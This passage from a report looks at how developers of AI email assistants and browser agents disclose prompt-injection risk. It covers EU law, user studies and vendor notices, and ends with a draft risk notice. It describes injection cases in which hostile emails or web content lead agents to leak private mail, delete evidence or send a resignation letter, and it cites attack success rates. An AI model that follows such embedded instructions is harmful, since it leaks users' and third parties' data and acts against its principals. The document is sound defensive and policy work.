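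Operators must also tell end users about the system's limitations and how it might fail, and notify them before a model update. Developers should share their test results with operators, so an employer could ask to see how often hostile emails succeeded in those tests.

The standard also requires organisations to include AI security in their training, adapt it to each person's role, and teach developers how to design AI systems securely. An organisation could comply by running a general course, although that may do little for developers who misunderstand the attack.

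National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European Standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. This deadline did not oblige software companies to comply with the standard, but a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract. Some of the IBM developers gave priority to risks that clients asked about, so the standard may have most of its effect through contracts.

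### Telling users after an attack

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for software and hardware that connect to a device or network. Its duties fall mainly on manufacturers, including any company that develops software and markets it under its own name, even free of charge. If customers install the email assistant as an app or a mail plug-in, its developer is a manufacturer, and the servers the developer runs for it count as part of the product. The act covers remote processing only as part of a product, so an assistant offered only as an online service may fall outside it.

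Article 14 of the act has applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale. It takes effect when the manufacturer learns of an "actively exploited vulnerability" or a severe incident, such as one that affects the product's ability to keep sensitive data confidential. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in somebody's system without the owner's permission. The developer's own tests would not count as active exploitation, because they are not carried out by a malicious actor.

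Suppose a developer learns from a customer's log that a stranger's email made the assistant send out a private letter. The developer must tell the affected users what happened and, where necessary, what they can do to limit the damage. Where appropriate, it must tell all its users, which would usually be sensible here because the same email could work on other customers' assistants.

The developer must also send an early warning within 24 hours to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national incident response team, followed by a fuller notification within 72 hours. Authorities cannot fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline. The act sets no fixed deadline for telling users, but the response team may tell users if the developer takes too long.

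The customer whose letter leaked may not be a user of the assistant, and Article 14 does not require the developer to tell her about the leak. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may cover her case. It requires the organisation responsible for personal data to inform the people concerned if a breach is likely to put them at high risk.

### Warning users beforehand

From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to supply the information listed in its Annex II with each product. Point 5 covers "any known or foreseeable circumstance" that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks when people use the product as intended or misuse it in a foreseeable way. Other points cover the product's security properties, the steps needed to use it securely, and how changes to it can affect the security of data.

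The email assistant handles strangers' messages and private mail together, a circumstance that is easy to identify. This is its intended use, so the developer could not blame the customer for misusing it.

Judging whether the risk is "significant" is harder. The act defines a significant risk as one whose technical characteristics suggest a high likelihood of an incident that could do severe harm. A test result of one leak per 100 hostile emails would be a weak reason to call the risk insignificant, because an attacker can send hundreds. Strong limits on what the assistant can reach would be a better reason. A developer in doubt has little to gain from not disclosing the risk, because the act does not penalise anyone for disclosing one that is not significant.

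Annex II information must be clear and in a language that users can easily understand. The manufacturer can provide it on paper or electronically and must keep it available for at least ten years. The annex does not require an employer to pass it on to staff, so a help page that only the IT department reads might be enough. The voluntary standard goes further and requires the operator to inform end users.

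Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 need to meet these requirements only if someone substantially modifies them on or after that date. An assistant launched in 2026 could therefore stay on sale for years without the Annex II information. Letting it send replies automatically might count as a substantial modification, because this could affect whether it meets the act's security requirements.

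A warning will not replace those requirements. Where applicable, products will have to be free of "known exploitable vulnerabilities" when they reach the market. A developer can probably still sell an email assistant that is open to prompt injection after limiting the damage an attack could do, assessing the remaining risk and disclosing it. A literal reading could rule out every such assistant, but the act's general requirement is for security that is appropriate to the risks, and point 5 would have little purpose if products could not carry any known risk. Authorities have not had to settle the question, because the requirement does not apply yet.

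The manufacturer must also keep its risk assessment and the information it gives users in its technical file. An authority that asks for the file can compare the risks the manufacturer knew about with what it told users. If the assessment describes leaks through hostile email and the user information mentions only "unexpected results", the manufacturer will struggle to explain the difference.

### What the AI Act requires

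Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system to design it so that people who interact with it directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The provider is the company that puts the finished system on the market, so for the email assistant it is the developer, not the company that trained the model. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, gave older systems more time to comply with a separate duty to mark generated content. But *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the amendments did not postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

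The employee knows that her assistant is AI, but her customers may not. If the assistant replies to them automatically, it should tell them that it is AI. If she approves each reply, it is less clear that the customers are interacting with the AI directly.

Telling people that a system is AI does not warn them that an attacker can hijack it. A supplier who reads "This reply was written by an AI assistant" may double-check the delivery date, because many people know that AI makes mistakes. But the label gives him no reason to suspect that a stranger's email could make the assistant reveal his prices, or that the reply he is reading follows a stranger's instructions. It leaves out what the assistant can read, what it can do and who can influence it. It would also remain accurate after a successful attack, when the supplier most needs a warning.

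Article 13 comes closer to requiring a security warning, but it applies only to high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to give deployers (the organisations that use the system) instructions that cover its level of cybersecurity and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. An assistant that screens job applicants would be high-risk, while one that answers routine business mail normally would not. The screening assistant's instructions should explain that a CV can contain hidden commands. The employer would receive this information, but Article 13 does not require anyone to pass it on to applicants.

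The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). They start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

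The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which could have helped employees by requiring providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that this duty was a burden, especially for smaller companies, and that Article 4 should instead require measures to support the development of AI literacy. An employer could cover prompt injection in AI literacy training, but Article 4 does not specifically require it.

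### The duties applied to the email assistant

The table shows the position in October 2026 for an assistant that customers install and that handles routine mail.

| Rule | Status | Who tells whom | What they must say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Binding since 11 September 2026 | Developer tells affected users, or all users | An attacker has exploited the assistant, and what users can do about it |
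| AI Act, Article 50 | Binding since 2 August 2026 | Developer designs the assistant to tell people who deal with it directly | They are dealing with AI |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Binding, in a weaker form since July 2026 | Developer and employer support their own staff's AI literacy | No set content on security |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex II | Binding from 11 December 2027 for new or substantially modified products | Developer tells users | Reading strangers' mail may lead to a significant security risk |
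| AI Act, Article 13 | Binding from 2 December 2027, but only if the assistant is high-risk | Developer tells the employer | Its level of cybersecurity and what could affect it |
| ETSI's standard and the UK code | Voluntary, available since 2025 | Developer tells the employer, who tells employees | Hostile email is an unresolved threat, ideally with its effects and advice |

### Whether a warning protects the developer from liability

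A clear warning will rarely shift responsibility from the developer to the user for harm that the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers. The directive applies, through national laws, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of harm from defects, even if nobody proves they were careless.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider a product's instructions and warnings when deciding whether it is defective. But according to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, and it remains fully liable even if a criminal exploited the defect. A court may reduce the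 compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so a user who ignored a specific warning could receive less.

It is uncertain whether a court would call an assistant defective just because it is vulnerable to prompt injection. If no developer can remove the weakness, the public may not be entitled to expect an assistant without it. People can more reasonably expect an assistant to have the available safeguards. An assistant that could send private mail to any address would be harder to defend than one that replies only to verified senders, whatever warnings its manual gave.

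The directive would not cover most of the harm in the email example. Under it, individuals, but not companies, can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for professional purposes. A privacy breach or a purely financial loss is not enough on its own to support a claim. The directive might apply if a hijacked assistant deleted the family photographs in someone's private mailbox, but a supplier whose prices were leaked would have to rely on other law, such as contract or negligence. The effect of a warning would then depend on the country, the terms of any contract and whether the supplier had received the warning.

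## How users understand the risks and respond to warnings

A warning only helps people who notice it, understand it and act on it. In experiments, most people who worked with a hijacked agent noticed nothing wrong, even when the software had warned them. People who knew about the risks were not reliably more careful than people who didn't. Warnings that interrupted the work worked better than a notice shown at the start, but most people still missed the attack.

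### What regular users do and know

In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) measured risky habits among ordinary users. In June and July 2024 they screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults, about a third of whom used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week. They analysed questionnaires from 906 of these regular users, 601 of whom used chatbots at work.

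At work, 39% gave the chatbot material they had not written, and 24% had connected it to another program, such as a calendar or office software. About 12% did both, which could let text written by a stranger affect something valuable. The figures for leisure time were lower, at 35%, 16% and 8%. Only about 6% in either setting had connected a chatbot to their email.

These habits are not careless in themselves, since summarising a supplier's PDF is the kind of task people use chatbots for. An email assistant always combines outside material with a connected program, so its users never make a separate decision that might make them stop and think.

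Grosse and Ebert asked users mostly about their behaviour, but two questions tested what they knew about data. About 54% did not know that a provider could use what they typed to improve its models, and 76% were unsure whether they could opt out. Prompt injection is harder to explain than either fact, so users probably know even less about it. More than a quarter of users had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, usually for fun, out of curiosity or to get information. They may not have realised that a stranger could attempt the same thing through a document.

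The only significant predictor of whether people connected a chatbot to other programs at work was whether they were allowed to use chatbots there. Concern about security or privacy was not a significant predictor. An employer's rules on chatbot use may matter more than how worried its staff are. All these answers are self-reported. They date from 2024, before agents were common, so more people have probably connected their chatbots to other software since.

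### Whether people notice an attack

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, studied AI agents that click and type on a screen as a person would. For comparison, they had 39 people in the United States each do six ordinary web tasks, such as looking up a flight booking, using an invented person's details. The researchers had added a different kind of attack to each task. For example, one web page asked for irrelevant private information, such as a credit score, and another hid harmful instructions in a privacy policy. Before and after each task, participants rated how willing they would be to give it to an AI agent.

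Participants' willingness did not change significantly for any of the six attacks, perhaps because they hadn't noticed them. Thirty-eight of the 39 participants accepted the privacy policy with the harmful instructions, and about three quarters entered private information that the task did not require.

The unchanged ratings have other possible explanations. A sample of 39 is too small to rule out a modest change. The participants had nothing to lose, because the details were not their own. They also never saw an agent fail, so they had little reason to revise their opinion of agents. Some of the results for people are uncertain too. The share who left a preselected paid subscription switched on is 35.9% in the paper's text but 76.9% in its table.

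Still, the results suggest that people may supervise agents poorly. The six agents that Chen and colleagues tested, all based on models from 2024 and early 2025, followed the instructions hidden in the privacy policy between 18% and 74% of the time. A person who would accept the same policy without reading it is unlikely to catch an agent's mistake.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested people who were working with a hijacked agent. Each of the 303 participants completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with an agent's help. The researchers had rigged every task. In the email task, a hostile message made the agent send private information in an automatic reply and then delete the evidence. Participants did not know the study was about security. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable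 in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

Among participants who had seen only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% could correctly describe the attack. Knowing that a task was risky did not help much. Participants rated an attack on a medical report the most serious (4.33 out of 5), but only 7.3% noticed it. Participants who were confident they could spot problems with AI did about as well as everyone else.

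People who had little trust in the agent's answers during a task noticed attacks more often than those who trusted them (23% versus 7%). Li and colleagues take this as evidence that scepticism protects people, but noticing something odd could also have caused people to lose trust in the agent. The low detection rates also partly reflect how well the attacks were hidden. If an agent deletes a message after sending it, someone reading its output may see no sign of the attack.

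### Which warnings helped

Li and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of three warnings.

| Warning | When it appeared | Participants who noticed something unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Once, at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder | As an icon and short text beside every response | 20.0% |
| Alert | When the agent's output was suspicious; it stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it | 25.0% |

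Only 24% of the people shown the disclaimer remembered seeing it. The alert was the most effective, but three quarters of the people who got it still noticed nothing wrong.

How much the alert helped depended on the task. Compared with the disclaimer, it raised detection from 6% to 40% when the agent wrote a poor cover letter, and from 10% to 50% when it gave a bad answer to a web search. In the email task, detection rose only from 9% to 15%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. Users can easily see that a letter reads badly, but to tell whether a reply leaks something, they have to know what was in the mailbox and who was entitled to it.

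These percentages are rough. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people each, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the 60 people in the alert group were split evenly across the three sets of tasks, 15% in the email task would be about three people out of 20. Every participant got a warning, so the experiment cannot show whether the disclaimer was better than no warning. The alert depended on identifying suspicious output, which a real product could not do reliably.

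Many participants who missed the attack trusted agents more after the experiment, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. Those who had seen warnings took them as a sign that the system was well protected. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". An employee who reads that her email assistant scans incoming mail for attacks might similarly check its replies less carefully.

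People say they want to be told more. In Li and colleagues' study, 61% asked for real-time warnings and 56% for periodic reminders. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 people about system prompts, and most wanted to know what the prompts contain and to have some control over them. But a survey preference is weak evidence that people would read the information during a busy working day.

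### Why knowledge may not be enough

Many developers who use coding agents often approve some actions without looking closely, even though they should understand these risks better than most people. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 70% of respondents who knew of an incident or worrying practice often did this for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents and how they had been recruited.

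Developers who approve actions freely may run into more incidents themselves, and the group that knew of no incidents had only 46 people. The result therefore does not show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

Developers who were more worried were somewhat more likely to take certain privacy measures, such as removing sensitive details from what they typed, but they were no more likely to use any of the safeguards in the survey, such as restricting the agent's access. This may be because removing a name takes a few seconds, whereas restricting an agent takes longer and may stop it from working.

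In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025), 76 freelance developers had to write code for storing passwords. Three of the four groups had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest MD5, an outdated method that protects passwords poorly. The researchers tested security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and published guidelines. These measures raised awareness, but 32% of the developers warned about insecure suggestions still accepted one. They wrongly believed it was secure, and many were confident in their choice.

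This experiment was about code that a model writes, so it is only indirect evidence about prompt injection. The 32% figure also doesn't show how much the warnings helped, because that depends on how many people would have accepted the suggestion without a warning. But the participants were professionals working on a task in their own field, and many of them still ended up with the wrong answer after being warned.

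Li and colleagues argue that expertise can make people more vulnerable, because experts concentrate on the quality of an agent's work and assume it is trustworthy. Among participants shown the disclaimer, 6.8% of technical professionals noticed an attack, compared with 9.6% of other participants. The differences were similarly small with the other two warnings. These differences are too small to establish that expertise makes people more vulnerable, but they also give no sign that it helps.

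### How people decide when software asks for approval

Many agents ask for permission before they act, which makes the user the last safeguard. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default.

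About 77% of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant permission if the agent could only read. That is sensible for most software, but an indirect prompt injection reaches the model through what it reads. An employee who thinks it is harmless to let an email assistant read their mail has misunderstood the risk. These practitioners were still wary of exposing personal data, and 59% said they would never let an agent access email or other personal information.

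People may also pay too little attention to the ways data can leave a system. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 36% of developers often approved access to the internet, outside services or connected tools without close review, the highest share for any action. They were most careful about letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% still often approved this without close review.

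Both surveys covered people who work with software. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant as it carried out 18 actions over a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the actions, such as reading the participants' recent bank transactions, went beyond what they had asked for. Each permission request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

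One group had to approve every action, and approved 40% of the seven excessive ones. A second group was asked only about ten actions that a model had singled out, including all seven excessive ones, and approved 46% of the excessive ones. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan did not assign all of the third group at random, so its result is less certain. All three groups felt highly in control.

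Some of these approvals were reasonable. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which could be useful even though nobody had requested it. Only 35% let it read private messages, and 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Because there was no attacker and participants were not risking their own money or privacy, the 40% is not an estimate of how often employees would approve a leak. It is still a good reason not to assume that they never would.

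The email assistant's risk record still lacks such an estimate. If employees approved 40% of harmful replies, requiring approval would cut a leak rate of one in 100 to one in 250. A well-disguised leak would probably get through more often. The team could measure the approval rate by adding harmful replies to a trial with a dummy mailbox and counting how many of them participants approve. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, participants should not know in advance that the trial is about security.

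### Habituation and the cost of paying attention

Salerno and colleagues review earlier research on browser warnings and security dialogs, which found that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, an effect called habituation. Studies of Android phones similarly found that people paid limited attention to permission requests and did not understand them well.

Agents seem to produce the same effect. About a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and the true share is probably higher. The researchers also cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But people who almost always give the same answer can easily start giving it without reading the request.

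Ignoring a warning can also be rational. Long before agents existed, security researchers pointed out that following security advice takes users' time on every occasion, while the harm it prevents is rare. Suppose an employee approves 40 replies a day and needs 15 seconds to check each one properly. Checking then takes ten minutes a day, or about 37 hours over 220 working days. If the assistant saves her an hour a day, the checking is worthwhile, but if it saves her only ten minutes, she gains nothing over writing the replies herself. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster.

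The employee also has less reason to check than her customers would like, and telling her to be careful does not change that. Checking takes her time, but if the assistant leaks a customer's prices or bank details, much of the harm falls on the customer.

Users probably become habituated to agents' approval requests as they do to browser warnings, because habituation depends on repetition and not on what the warning is about. Other findings about browser warnings may not apply to agents. A browser usually warns people because it has detected a specific problem with a website, and they can often easily go elsewhere. Most of an agent's approval requests are for legitimate actions, so a request is not in itself a sign of danger, and refusing it means the work doesn't get done. A wording or design that works well in a browser might therefore have little effect on an approval screen.

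Advice about phishing may not carry over either, because it teaches people to distrust messages from strangers, whereas a hijacked assistant presents the harmful text as its own work. Li and colleagues argue that people who have delegated a task stop asking whether something is safe and ask only whether the task is done. Findings about coding agents have a different limitation, because their users can often inspect the exact changes to a file, while an employee looking at a proposed reply may not be able to tell where each fact in it came from.

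### What a warning has to do

This research suggests that warnings should be rare, appear when the user is making a decision, name a specific harm and offer a safer action. The evidence is much better for some of these recommendations than for others.

There is moderately strong evidence that the timing of a warning matters. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the alert roughly tripled the share of people who noticed an attack, compared with the disclaimer. Timing may explain only part of the difference, since the alert also drew attention to a particular piece of output. When an email assistant asks before sending, employees decide on the approval screen, so a warning they saw only when installing the assistant would probably do little.

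The evidence that warnings should name a specific harm is indirect. Yan's participants all saw specific descriptions, so the experiment could not test them against vague ones. But their decisions depended heavily on the consequence described, as the gap between the phone call and the public announcement shows. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review, including destructive commands. A warning such as "This reply uses an email from another customer" gives an employee something to check, unlike a notice that "AI can make mistakes". Ordinary code could produce the specific warning from the log of messages the assistant retrieved.

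The case for offering a safer action is the weakest, because none of these studies compared warnings with and without one. It rests on the finding that alerts helped most when checking was easy, and on the concerned developers who removed sensitive details but did not adopt safeguards. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. If an employee can only send a reply or cancel it, heeding a warning means giving up the work. A button that redrafts the reply using only the sender's own messages would let her finish it.

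There is good evidence that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, but little evidence that showing fewer warnings restores their attention. Yan's second and third groups had to make about 10 or 11 decisions instead of 18 and were no more careful. However, the first group spent only about two and a half minutes in total on its decisions, which may be too short for habituation to develop. Fewer warnings could also do harm if users assume that a reply without one is safe. The assistant's developers could reduce both problems by letting code handle the easy cases. The code could let replies through without a warning if they contain only the sender's own order details, and show a warning only when a reply draws on somebody else's mail.

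## Writing a risk notice that lets users choose

Even a clear, well-timed warning leaves the employee with little to decide if she can only accept the risk or stop using the assistant. To make an informed choice, she must know about and understand the risks that could change her decision. She also needs another workable way to do the job, and she must be able to refuse the risky part without losing the whole product.

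A notice can fail on any one of these conditions. A developer may mention hostile emails only on page 30 of a manual. A user may not realise that "data exfiltration" means somebody copying her files. "Don't use this with confidential mail" is no alternative for someone whose whole mailbox is confidential, and an employee cannot refuse a feature that her employer has switched on for everyone. A user who asks the assistant to deal with routine questions has not accepted the risk of a leak, just as the programmers in IBM's tests did not approve every action by tagging an issue.

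### Microsoft's notice about agents in Windows

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows setting that gives AI agents their own accounts and a separate workspace, where they can click, type and open files while the user does something else. Microsoft warns that malicious content in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead to "data exfiltration or malware installation". Either harm could reasonably change someone's mind about turning the setting on. It is off by default, and users who leave it off lose only the agents.

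However, the person who decides may not be the person at risk. Only an administrator can turn on the setting, and doing so enables it for every user of the computer. In a household, one person who wants an agent to sort photos could enable agents for everyone else, including people who have never seen the notice.

Microsoft has also changed its wording. In November 2025, it told people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users*. On the current page, last updated in December 2025, Microsoft recommends that people read the information and understand the implications. Under the earlier wording, anyone who didn't understand the risk should leave the setting off, but the current wording doesn't make clear what they should do.

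The controls improved over the same few weeks. In November, agents could get read and write access to six personal folders, including Documents and Pictures, once the setting was on. In newer preview versions, Windows asks for consent when an agent requests those folders, and users can choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent. The choice appears to cover all six folders together, so a user cannot share her downloads without also sharing her documents. Still, a user who never saw the original notice can see the consent request when an agent tries to access her files.

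### OpenAI's labels and Lockdown Mode

OpenAI labels risky features and offers a separate setting to restrict them. In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would put the label "Elevated Risk" on a short list of features whose network access creates risks that the industry has not fully addressed. One example is internet access for Codex, its coding assistant. The settings screen shows the label and explains what changes, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. Developers can also restrict Codex to a list of approved websites.

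OpenAI argues that some users may be comfortable with these risks and should be able to decide for themselves, which is close to the idea of informed choice. On the help page for the label, OpenAI names prompt injection as one of the risks and states that its standard warranties don't cover labelled features. Users who turn one on therefore accept weaker promises from the company as well as a higher risk.

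OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once it decides that better security has reduced the risk enough for general use. It set no threshold for this in the announcement, so a user who sees no label can't tell how much risk OpenAI considers acceptable.

Lockdown Mode gives users a safer way to keep using ChatGPT. It limits browsing to stored copies of web pages and disables features such as agent mode, so that a misled model has fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that a hostile instruction in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer, and that data might still escape through connected apps or an undiscovered technique. Users with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat to use the disabled features.

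OpenAI first offered the mode to organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June 2026. Simon Willison, a software developer who often writes about prompt injection and is usually critical of agent products, wrote that this one "looks really good to me" (Willison, 2026). Its main weakness as an alternative is that few people may consider it. At launch, OpenAI described it as unnecessary for most users, which could discourage someone who has just connected ChatGPT to her work email from trying it.

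*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attack on Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, that anyone who uses email can understand. In a test, OpenAI's automated attacker put a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent the chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI also advised users to avoid broad requests, such as asking the agent to review their email and do whatever is needed, which is close to what the employee asks of her assistant.

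OpenAI's help page for the browser's agent, *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, was vaguer. The company told users they could run the agent while logged out of websites, which it said helps reduce the risk of attackers getting past its safeguards. It did not name prompt injection or mention hostile emails. A user who read only this page would have learned of a safer option but not how an attack could reach her.

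OpenAI ended support for Atlas on 9 August 2026, as GeekWeek's *To już koniec ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI wyjaśnia, co dalej z przeglądarką AI* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed Atlas users to a desktop app and a Chrome extension. For browser tasks in Chrome, OpenAI now advises users not to send secrets unless the task requires it and they are there to review each prompt.

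OpenAI gives no attack success rates in the announcement of the label and Lockdown Mode, or on the Lockdown Mode and Atlas pages. It does publish such rates in its system cards, but few ordinary users are likely to look there.

### Anthropic's notice about Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read pages, click and type using the accounts the user is logged in to. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* calls prompt injection the biggest risk and gives the example of an email containing invisible instructions for Claude to retrieve the user's bank statements and share them. It adds that "the risk is not zero" and reports that less than 0.08% of attacks succeeded in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.8 with current safeguards.

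Users could easily misread that figure. Even at 0.08%, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once. The rate also depends heavily on the test. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with its improved safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) gives 16.7% for the same model with the strongest safeguards of November 2025. For the later figure, Anthropic used stronger attacks from professional testers and changed some of the model's settings. A user who relied on the earlier figure would have badly underestimated what a skilled attacker could do.

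In the same post's results for newer models, 3.8% of attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded when it had no additional safeguards. With the safeguards on, none of these attacks did, and the highest rate for any of the newer models was 0.3%, for Claude Fable 5.

Some of Anthropic's advice is hard to follow. Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension for work accounts with sensitive company data or on sites that contain other people's personal information. Nearly every mailbox contains such information. Yet in the post on general release, Anthropic promotes the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals, many of which presumably hold sensitive company data. Someone who followed the advice literally would lose much of the product's value. A separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts is a more workable suggestion, and so is the option to approve every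 action.

By default, users no longer approve every action, and the extension carries out actions automatically if a classifier approves them. When Anthropic tested the extension in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Willison (2025) called the lower figure a "catastrophic failure rate" and noted that Anthropic did not recommend letting the extension act without human intervention. Better test results may justify the change, but a user who accepts the default may not realise that she has made a choice about risk.

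| Notice | Harm named | Safer way to keep using the product | Who can refuse | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, agents in Windows | Data theft and malware | Deny an agent access to personal folders | An administrator decides for the whole computer, but newer versions ask for consent to folder access | None |
| OpenAI, "Elevated Risk" label | Depends on the feature | Leave the feature off, or restrict it where the settings allow | Whoever controls the feature's settings | None in the announcement |
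| OpenAI, Lockdown Mode | Data theft and wrong answers | Turn the mode on | The user of a personal account, or an organisation's administrator | None |
| Anthropic, Claude in Chrome | Data theft, such as a leak of bank statements | Approve every action, or use a separate browser profile | The user, or an organisation's administrator | Less than 0.08% in Anthropic's own tests |

None of these notices comes with evidence that users understand it.

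### A notice for the email assistant

The notice below has three layers: a short message when the employee turns the assistant on, a prompt before a risky reply, and a page for anyone who wants the details. It describes the product from the risk record, so the people, companies and test results are invented.

A notice without an alternative would give the employee little choice, so the developers have added an option. Code can limit the assistant to messages that the person she is answering has sent or received, so that little can leak if an email is hostile. The assistant is still useful in this mode.

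The employee sees this when she turns the assistant on:

> A stranger's email can trick this assistant into putting your private mail into a reply. You can limit it to mail that the person you are answering has already seen.
>
> [Limit it (recommended)] [Let it search my mailbox] [Leave it off]

The limited mode should be the default, so that someone who clicks without reading gets the safer version. An administrator should be able to require this mode but not to force a full mailbox search on everyone. This avoids the problem with the Windows setting, where one person can accept a risk on behalf of others.

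If she allows the search, she sees a second message only when the assistant has read something the recipient has not. Other replies go to the ordinary approval screen without a warning.

> To write this reply to Dana Reyes at Northfield, the assistant read an email from another customer, Harlow Ltd. Dana has not seen that email. Check that the reply gives nothing away from it.
>
> [Rewrite without Harlow's email] [Show Harlow's email] [Send as it is]

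The message refers to what the assistant read because the log records which emails it retrieved, but not which of them influenced the reply. Code should take the names from the company's address book, since an attacker can choose an email's display name and subject line. The rewrite button should run the model again without Harlow's email in its input. If the software only instructed the model to leave those details out, the model could still include them.

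Both messages link to the detailed page:

> *What could go wrong?*
>
> Someone could send you an email that contains instructions for the assistant. They may be in an attachment, or look like part of an ordinary enquiry. If the assistant follows them, it could put prices, contact details or other private text from your mailbox into a reply. It could also write something false, such as a wrong delivery date. Once you approve the reply, it goes out in your name and you probably cannot get it back.
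>
> *How often does this happen?*
>
> We do not know how often this happens in real use. On 2 October 2026 we sent the assistant 100 different hostile emails, three times each, with mailbox search on. Private text appeared in 3 of the 300 replies it proposed. A tester who could change the emails after each failure succeeded 4 times in 200 attempts. We have not measured how often people notice a harmful reply before they approve it, or how often a hostile email leads to a false one.
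>
> *What have we done about it?*
>
> The assistant can reply only to the person who wrote to you, and only after you approve the exact text. It cannot search your finance, legal or personnel folders. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so they still apply if the assistant follows hostile instructions. They do not stop it from proposing a harmful reply.
>
> *What can you do?*
>
> Limit the assistant to mail that the other person has already seen. You can do this for a single reply, or change the setting at any time under Settings. This greatly reduces the risk of a leak, but a reply can still contain false statements. Check dates, prices and bank details against your own records. Do not use the assistant in a mailbox for finance, legal or personnel matters.
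>
> *Whose information is at risk?*
>
> Your information is at risk, and so is that of anyone whose messages are in your mailbox. Most of those people have not seen this page. If someone asks you to keep their mail away from the assistant, add their address to the blocked list under Settings.
>
> *What if you have sent something you should not have?*
>
> Tell your IT team straight away and keep the message. The log shows which emails the assistant read and what it sent, so your company can find out whom to warn.
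>
> We last changed this page on 7 October 2026. We will review it by 15 January 2027, or sooner if we change the model or what it can read and do.

The page gives counts instead of "1%" because users could mistake a percentage for their own chance of a leak. The figure covers only cases where the assistant received a hostile email, and an employee may receive none this year or 50 in one afternoon. The counts also show how little testing the figure is based on.

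### Why "AI can make mistakes" is not enough

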